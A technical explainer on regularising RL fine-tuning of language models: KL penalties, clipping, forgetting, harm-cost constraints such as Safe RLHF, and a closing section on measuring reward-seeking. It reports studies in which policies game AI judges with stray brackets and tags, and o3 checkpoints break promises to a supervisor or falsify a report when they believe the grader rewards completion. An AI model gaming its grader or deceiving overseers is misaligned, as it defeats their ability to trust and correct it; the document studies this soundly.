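3. After the first step, the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses. To correct for this, training weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the sampling model.
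4. Once a token's ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction that training favours, PPO and GRPO give no further incentive to move it. The usual range is 0.8 to 1.2.
5. The updated policy becomes the next sampling model, and the limit now applies to distance from this new model.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy compares the model being trained with the same frozen model in every round. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives GRPO's objective, which includes both this penalty and clipping. A developer can remove either one and keep the other.

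A token that starts with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% in the first round and 1.44% in the second, and could reach 95% after 25 rounds without crossing the limit. By then, a penalty towards the original model would be about 4.6 nats each time the policy wrote that token. Limiting drift from the sampling model keeps each update reliable, but it doesn't keep the policy near a model that the developer trusts, so the formal guarantees of a KL penalty don't apply.

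Drift from the sampling model is a bigger problem on long tasks. The policy may be updated while an agent is still working, so that one version starts the task and another finishes it. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The Olmo 3 team corrects for this difference by multiplying the loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap.

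Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a terminal, training was stable with fewer than five assistant turns and less stable with more than ten. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it.

Removing every form of KL penalty can be risky, though. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with a reward only at the end of each task and a KL penalty towards the sampling model. Without that penalty, GRPO's error increased during training, even with the limit on token ratios still in place.

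Ratios are also a poor measure of drift for rare tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.03% exceeds the usual limit on the ratio but moves only 0.02 percentage points of probability, while raising it from 50% to 59% stays within the limit and moves nine points. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 so that rare tokens could gain probability faster. A newer method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates how much probability has moved and leaves a token out of the update if the amount is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi also leave out tokens that have drifted too far, by their own rules.

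### Estimating and clipping the penalty

No one can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so training estimates it from the responses that the policy writes. The simplest estimate for a token is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This is right on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference policy gives the token a higher probability. GRPO usually uses another estimate, called k3, which *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) writes as

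$$\rho - \log \rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, while the reference policy gives them 25% and 75%. The simple estimate is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second. The k3 estimate is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both estimates average 0.14, the true KL divergence, but k3 varies much less and is never negative.

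Two recipes with the same β can also restrain a policy differently, depending on where they put the KL estimate. As Lambert's textbook explains, PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. When the k3 estimate is in the loss, its gradient, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the policy. That divergence mainly penalises the policy for no longer writing things the reference policy often writes, and penalises new behaviour less.

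A single response with an extreme log ratio can dominate the KL estimate for a whole batch. A common remedy is to clip each response's log ratio to between −τ and τ, which Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, clipping limits the range of the reward minus the penalty to at most 1 + 2βτ, and their bound on the sampling error grows in proportion to this maximum range. At β = 0.05, the maximum range is 2 for τ = 10 and 11 for τ = 100.

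A smaller clipping threshold τ reduces noise but adds an error that more data can't remove. With τ at 10, the penalty stops growing once a response's log ratio reaches 10, so a response with a log ratio of 30 gets the same penalty as one with 10. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty where drift is greatest, so it seems wise to record the unclipped KL divergence and how often clipping occurs.

The developer also has to choose β. Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence and adjusted β at each step:

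$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

With an adaptive KL penalty, if the KL divergence is 13 nats and the target is 10, the penalty coefficient β rises by 2% per step until the policy moves back. This makes runs easier to compare because they end up about the same distance from the reference policy. Most recipes that keep the penalty now use a small fixed β, such as 0.05 in the open-source training library open-instruct.

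Developers can measure the KL divergence without penalising it. In a run Lambert shows of a 7-billion-parameter model with β at zero, the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this healthy, and says that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Forgetting

Staying close to the starting model might also preserve its existing skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. The experiments covered mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter language model, as well as a robotics task. Reinforcement learning barely changed performance on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill at the expense of old ones.

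They attribute this to reinforcement learning reweighting responses the policy already generates. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, keeping only its correct answers gives a policy that always solves it, at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original. No policy that always solves the problem is closer to the original. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a pass/fail reward converges to this closest successful policy. Supervised fine-tuning instead pulls the model towards whatever answers are in the dataset, however unlikely the model was to generate them.

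They also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Lambert's lecture quotes an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve explains 96% of the variation in forgetting, but that figure comes from a small image classifier trained to tell even digits from odd ones. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across its language models, tasks and training methods. Part of the gap may be noise, since the paper estimated each KL divergence from 100 examples. But a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting. After training on MMLU, a general knowledge test, one model had a larger KL divergence when it learned from a larger model's answers than when it learned from its own, yet it had forgotten less.

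Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. The other tasks included two safety tests, though the average could hide a decline in one of them.

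GRPO showed about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting with the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.05 and at zero, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. GRPO limited forgetting because it trained the policy on its own current output. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

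Preventing forgetting therefore seems a weak reason to keep the penalty when training on verifiable rewards, though this may change for larger models or harder tasks. The language models in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and in Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

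### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's old skills and still narrow how it approaches the task it is learning. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) study this narrowing in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. In sharpening, the policy concentrates on solutions it already finds easily. A single attempt is then more likely to succeed, but the policy may solve fewer problems when it gets many attempts at each. This can stall further training, because the policy can't learn from correct solutions it never generates.

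One remedy is to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for this goal is the same as in ordinary training with a different penalty strength for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p)^{k-1}}$$

Here $p$ is the best policy's success rate on that prompt. Take β = 0.5 and k = 4. For a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, the effective β is 0.29, and the best policy solves it 24% of the time, compared with 7% in ordinary training. For a problem that the reference policy solves 90% of the time, the effective β is about 130, and the success rate stays at about 90% instead of rising to 98.5%. A uniform penalty can't treat the two problems differently, so increasing it to preserve variety on easy problems also limits progress on hard ones.

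They trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on the harder AIME 2026. The advantage of ordinary training shrank as the models were given more attempts at each problem. Compared with ordinary training, setting k to 2 or 4 usually lowered single-attempt accuracy but improved results with many attempts. The method estimates the reference policy's success rate on each prompt once, before training, which adds at most 5% to training time. On programming problems, a version that changes the rewards instead of the penalty also reduced sharpening in GRPO without a KL term, so developers who have dropped the penalty can still control the variety of a model's outputs.

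### Resetting the reference policy

When the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge, developers still need protection from its errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to provide that protection while letting the policy move further from its starting point.

One option is to periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. This reached higher gold rewards than any fixed β tested. In theory, it should do no better than a weaker penalty. Each reset multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β) once more, so the optimal policy after four rounds is the same as with a quarter of the original β.

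Their explanation is about how training reaches the optimum. Early in each round, the reward rises quickly and the gradient is large, meaning small changes to the policy's parameters change its average reward a lot. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles where small changes affect the reward less. The reward model also predicted the gold reward model's preferences more accurately there, so the next round started with more reliable scores.

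The researchers tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. They also helped the smaller of two Qwen models but not the larger one, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%. In a separate test on chat data, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for two models and worse for a third. Resets need many more training steps, and the policy can move further from the original model with every round.

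### Penalising the gradient norm

The other method drops the KL penalty and instead subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared norm (size) of the gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the response greatly changes its score. Such a peak is probably an error if true quality changes gradually between similar responses. For example, a few odd brackets might raise a judge's score without improving the answer.

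To apply the penalty, training computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one setup this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

The table compares this method against a KL penalty and against no penalty, using Qwen 2.5 models. For chat, the reward came from a model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and the figures are win rates judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. For school mathematics, the figures are percentages of correct answers.

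| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

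The KL penalty helped with reward models and AI judges but was useless or harmful with rule-based checks, so the teams that dropped it for verifiable rewards were probably right. Dropping it with an AI judge severely harmed the larger policy, even though the judge had the correct answer. In one run, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so a rising norm may be a useful warning sign.

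The gradient penalty did best in every row, but these policies are small by current standards. For chat, the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues state several limits. Their proof assumes continuous actions, while language models choose between discrete tokens. It also assumes that true quality changes gradually, which may not hold when only one answer is correct. Above all, the penalty can't remove flat errors and may even favour them. If a reward model gives every long answer a slightly higher score, there may be no sharp peak to avoid, and the gradient norm would not reveal the error.

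### Choosing a setting

The type of reward matters most in deciding whether to keep, change or drop the KL penalty. If a test suite has gaps the policy can exploit, treating the suite like an AI judge is safer. The advice on long tasks with a reward model or AI judge is the least certain, because it extrapolates from the experiments on single responses and from Lambert's account of agent training.

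| Reward | Length of task | Start with | Signs that it is too tight | Signs that it is too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One response | A KL penalty, with resets or a gradient penalty as trial alternatives | Held-out judges prefer the policy from a run with a smaller β | The reward rises while held-out judges' ratings fall, or one style takes over |
| AI judge | One response | A KL penalty or a gradient penalty | Accuracy on problems with known answers levels off, then rises when the penalty is weaker | The judge's score rises while that accuracy falls, odd formatting spreads, or the gradient norm jumps |
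| Reward model or AI judge | Many turns | A KL penalty measured over the whole task, plus a limit on drift from the sampling model | The agent hardly improves on tasks that the reference policy rarely completes | The score rises while checked results get worse, or training collapses |
| Rule-based check | One response | No KL penalty, but regular measurement of the KL divergence | With a penalty, accuracy is lower than in a run without one | The policy solves fewer problems in many attempts than it did before training, or gets worse at hard ones |
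| Rule-based check | Many turns | No KL penalty, but a limit on drift from the sampling model | Updates leave out many tokens and the success rate stays flat | The success rate collapses, especially on tasks of more than ten turns |

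## Adding explicit constraints on harmful behaviour

A developer who can describe a particular harm can train a model for the highest reward that keeps that harm below a chosen level, whereas the KL penalty penalises every change in the model's behaviour. Setting this limit requires a second score, called a cost, that measures harm separately from the reward.

### How a multiplier enforces a limit

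Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the policy's average reward minus any KL penalty, and $J_C(\pi)$ its average cost. The developer wants the highest $J_R$ for which $J_C$ is at most $d$. The usual method combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier λ is the price of harm. Training alternates between improving the policy on reward − λ × cost and adjusting λ to the latest measured cost $\hat J_C$:

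$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

The penalty weight λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy is within it. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) uses this rule with η = 0.5 and caps λ at 10.

Suppose a harmful response costs 1 and any other response costs 0, the limit is 10%, and λ starts at 1. For one prompt, a harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a refusal has a reward of 0.87. Here are three updates:

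| Update | Measured harm rate | Change in λ | New λ | Harmful answer's reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 20% | +0.05 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 4% | −0.03 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

The refusal becomes the better response after the second update. After the third, the harmful answer is slightly ahead again.

Training with a fixed weighted sum also uses reward − λ × cost, but λ never changes. Some fixed weight would lead to the same optimal policy, but the developer has to find it. Suppose the reference policy helps with a harmful request half the time, the reward is higher by 1 for helping, and β is 0.5. A weight of 2.1 then brings the optimal policy's harm rate to 10%. If the next reward model raises that difference to 2, the same weight leaves the harm rate at 45%, while a multiplier would rise to 3.1 and restore 10%. So a developer training a new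 model can reuse the limit more safely than the weight. *SafeDojo* (2026) cites this sensitivity to a hand-chosen weight as its reason for training a robot-control model with a multiplier.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied this method to RLHF. An annotator who gives one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm, so Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

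The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a cost model $C$. A limit on the cost needs a fixed zero point, which comparisons can't supply, so the cost model's loss also uses the safety labels. For a more harmful response $y_w$ and a less harmful one $y_l$, with $s = +1$ for a harmful label and $-1$ for a safe one, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{C(y_l)-C(y_w)}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{-s_w C(y_w)}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{-s_l C(y_l)}\big)$$

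Because of the last two terms, a cost of 0 means that a harmful label is as likely as a safe one, and a cost of 3 means a 95% chance of a harmful label.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they capped the average cost instead, at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two. In each round, they collected labels on the newest model's responses, retrained the reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

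Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, over three rounds. The share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

The new data and the attacks must have contributed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates it better. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since some fixed weight has the same optimum as Safe RLHF, the multiplier's advantage probably came from how training proceeded, or from the wide gaps between the weights tested.

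The experiments covered only single-turn conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to prompts with images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

### Capping parts of the reward

A developer can also limit the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a person's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Training on either reward alone led to overoptimisation. Quality peaked at a reward value they call the proxy point. They measured quality by averaging other automatic text metrics, not by using human ratings.

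The two rewards are correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the peaks found for each reward separately. A developer therefore can't find each reward's cap on its own.

The method that worked best held both rewards at their proxy points while keeping the KL divergence from the original model as small as possible. Its multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it rises above its proxy point. Maximising the combined reward with a ceiling on each part did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to less stable training. Setting the targets 10% too low reduced quality somewhat, and overoptimisation returned when they were 10% too high.

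Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. A search that adjusted the targets within a single run also did well, though it sometimes settled on a local peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the idea to a single learned reward model, estimating the peak several times and using the most cautious estimate. All these methods need a trusted measure of quality. The caps are useful because they can limit each reward at a different point, but a developer should probably measure them again for a stronger policy, which may exploit a reward at a different value.

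### What an average limit allows

A policy can meet a 1% limit on harmful responses even if it always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts. Training favours this pattern because a harmful response improves the Lagrangian objective whenever it adds more than λ in reward. Harm therefore concentrates on the prompts where a harmful response increases the reward most, and an attacker can send only those prompts.

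Averaging a learned cost also lets very safe responses offset dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. For example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The paper's method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so safe responses can't cancel the penalty for unsafe ones.

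The table shows the percentage of responses after training that the cost model judged safe. The same cost model supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, although they mostly cover different prompts.

| Starting model | Judge | Before training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 44.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 23.7 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
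| Llama 3.2 3B | Cost model | 41.6 | 76.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4 | 22.0 | 45.9 | 68.6 |

RePO clearly helped, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of its responses unsafe.

The average cost measured on a sample may also be lower than the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which trains the policy under a stricter limit than the real one, then tests it on held-out prompts. The policy passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the real limit. Otherwise, the method reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 3 and a 10% error rate, the bound is about 0.06 above the measured average, so if the limit is zero, the measured average must be about −0.06 or lower for the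 policy to pass.

Under its assumptions, HC-RLHF returns a policy that breaks the limit on harm in at most 10% of runs. This never happened in 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is just enough evidence to support that figure. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged a 3-billion-parameter HC-RLHF model more harmless than a Safe RLHF one 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time.

The guarantee covers only the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, so nothing in the training makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. A certificate that the average is below zero therefore doesn't show that most responses are safe.

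Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. Ideally, the policy's cost would be at or below the reference policy's at every percentile. They report that their models are less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on an unfamiliar benchmark, and competitive in helpfulness. But the constraint they train with adds up the percentiles that improved and ignores those that got worse. If the cost fell by 2 at 99% of percentiles and rose by 100 at the worst 1%, the constraint would count an improvement of 1.98. A developer worried about rare disasters would need to give the worst percentiles more weight, which makes such an outcome less likely.

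Setting a separate limit for each category of harm is a practical compromise. If about 300 responses in a category include no harmful ones, we can be 95% confident that the category's harm rate is below 1%. Testing 14 categories this way takes about 4,200 responses. Testing each prompt to the same standard would take about 300 responses per prompt, far more than training normally samples.

### When the cost score is wrong

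The multiplier responds only to harm that the cost model detects. Suppose a request has two possible harmful answers, and the cost model detects only one of them. The reference policy refuses 90% of the time, gives the detected answer 9% of the time, and gives the undetected one 1% of the time. Both harmful answers have a reward 1 higher than refusing, and β is 0.25. If the multiplier holds detected harm at 1%, the optimal policy gives the undetected harmful answer 37% of the time, which brings the total harm rate to 38%.

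Cost models also flag harmless text. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. It marked as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the answer mentioned lock picking. They also attribute such errors to training on both comparisons and safety labels. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, into the unsafe range, only because the other responses are safer. Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels.

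A cost score can rank responses well and still make a limit useless, because the multiplier depends on the average score. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, with 10% limits on both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. The scorer estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the true rate was 2%. To meet the limit under that scorer, the policy would have needed a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, which pushed the policy to refuse less and worked against the harm limit.

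Han corrected the averages using about 200 labelled responses per question. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, the harm rate was 8.9% without limits, 7.6% with uncorrected limits and 4.8% with corrected ones. The refusal rate on 100 harmless but risky-looking requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. The same judge measured harm and supplied the labels for the correction, but labels from a different judge gave similar results in a related setup (6.6% harm compared with 6.1%).

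The scorer's error on harm changed as the policy trained, so a correction made for one model may not suit the next. Limits set on training prompts also don't carry over exactly to new ones. In another of Han's tests, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on held-out prompts, so the policy exceeded only the 5% limit.

### Multipliers that swing or have no effect

A multiplier responds to harm that has already happened. It keeps rising until the measured rate of harm drops below the limit, by which time the multiplier may be high enough to make the policy refuse too much. The multiplier then falls and harm returns. Averaging recent measurements reduces noise but adds delay. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers within a fixed range and used little or no momentum in the updates, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high long after the policy had met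 the limit.

The usual convergence theory applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the final one. If the harm rate alternates between 0.5% and 1.5%, the average meets a 1% limit, but the developer might release a checkpoint with a rate of 1.5%. Testing checkpoints on held-out prompts and choosing one based on the results is therefore safer than taking the last one.

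Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, a penalty weight of 500 ensures that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by no more than 0.01. In practice they used a moderate weight without calculating this bound, so the guarantee doesn't cover their trained model. Human evaluators preferred it to earlier methods in about 60% of comparisons, but much of that preference may be due to the new cost model.

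With GRPO, raising the multiplier λ may have no effect on training, because GRPO divides the differences between the rewards for responses to a prompt by their standard deviation. If two responses have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the reward for that prompt depends only on harm, they count as +1 and −1 whatever the value of λ. In Han's runs with this flaw, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the harm rate ended at 10.2%, higher than with no limit on harm.

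*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are several scores, changing one multiplier also changes the weight of the reward and of every other limit. The paper fixes this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian, but it kept policies closer to their limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without lowering performance.

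### Harm spread over many actions

A limit on harm in single responses gives little assurance that an agent taking hundreds of actions is safe, because small risks add up over a long task. Some harm also isn't visible in any single action. Reading customer records, compressing a folder and uploading a file can each be normal work for an agent, but together they can leak private data.

The limit should therefore apply to the whole task. Girgis and colleagues do this by recording whether the agent broke a rule at any point, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of tasks contain a violation. In their grid world, the rules were to stay off lava and keep the battery charged, and a program can detect violations of both perfectly. A data leak is harder to detect because the grader has to read the full record of the task and understand how the steps fit together. Even a limit on whole tasks can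 miss harm that an agent spreads over several tasks.

### Which limits a developer can check

Written rules are an alternative to a learned cost. Han's scorer answers questions such as whether a response gives substantive, actionable help with a harmful request. Each question defines what a yes and a no mean, so the limit applies to something a person can also count. A learned cost may pick up harms that nobody thought to write down, and it can express degrees of severity, but its average has no plain meaning. An AI grader can still make mistakes when it checks written rules, as Han's refusal figures show.

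| How the developer measures harm | What it tends to miss | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on people's judgements | Harm unlike its training data, or harm without the usual keywords | People label a random sample of responses, including ones with a low cost |
| AI grader answering written questions | Harm that no question covers | People and a different AI model answer the same questions |
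| Program reading a record of the agent's actions | Harm done through permitted actions | Staged violations, and inspection of the affected systems |

A constraint's independence from the reward matters more as models improve. A reward model and a cost model trained on the same people's judgements are likely to fail on the same outputs. If a flaw in some code is too subtle for annotators to notice, the reward model will overrate the code and the cost model will underrate its harm, and a stronger policy can write more code with such flaws.

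Evaluators can check which files an agent deletes, how much money it spends and which addresses it contacts without judging the quality of its work. Limits on these actions therefore remain enforceable when the agent outperforms its evaluators, provided that it can't alter the records. People can also still recognise when a model refuses a harmless request, however capable it is. But limits on manipulation, subtly bad advice or hidden flaws can't be independently checked once evaluators can't recognise those harms. In such cases, it seems wiser to restrict what the model can access than to rely on a low average harm score.

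## Testing whether the model follows the task or the grader

A trained model can score well, remain near its reference policy and stay within every limit on harm without having learned to do what its developers intended. It may instead have learned to predict and produce what the grader will reward. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output, in training or in a test. The two behaviors lead to different results on work that no grader can judge, which is where developers most need the model to do what they intended.

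### Why good scores don't settle the question

If the grader rewards the intended behaviour on every training prompt, a model that does what its developers intend will write the same responses as one that does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two models will also get the same rewards, KL divergence from the reference policy and cost scores. A developer who thought the two equally likely before training should still think so after 10,000 perfect scores, because either model would have produced them.

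A model that always does the task and a model that always satisfies the grader earn different rewards only on prompts where the grader and the developers disagree, and on those prompts training favours the model that satisfies the grader. If the grader rewards the wrong response on 2% of prompts, the first model scores 98% and the second scores 100%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, calls the second model's behaviour reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, without any notion of a grader, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

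Reward-seeking may also be unusually hard to train away. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to learn to collect a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the game level, so the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin during training exposes and corrects that mistake. It wouldn't correct reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker would follow the coin anywhere to earn the reward. Training against a particular kind of misbehavior may likewise teach a reward-seeker only that the grader now punishes it.

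### Giving a model opposite beliefs about the grader

One way to test whether a model follows the task or the grader is to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because the model may not believe the statement or may think it is a test. In one such attempt, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

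Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model the belief by fine-tuning it on made-up documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat the belief as fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on that information, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

A single belief would still be ambiguous. Suppose the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts writing more of them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So the documents also state that another party wants the opposite, namely an explicit loop. The other party is either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. A second copy of the model learns the reverse of both claims. Let $p$ be how often the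 code uses comprehensions when it comes from the copy that believes the grader wants them, and $q$ how often when it comes from the other copy. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where each term is the logarithm of a rate's odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are more informative than percentages here because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

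To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users even for the version trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the result suggests that a small gap alone is weak evidence.

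### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gap changed much less when the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and EU law. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to authorities in general.

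Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they couldn't finish without a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
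|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. A second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

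The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate. This checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended largely on what it believed would score well.

This result may not generalise far, because the evidence for a rise comes from one training run of one model, on mostly short programming tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model gets. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was small or uncertain. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap on a new model might only mean that the documents failed to instil the intended belief. They didn't check broadly whether the fine-tuning changed the models in other ways,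 and a more capable model might notice that someone had planted a belief in it.

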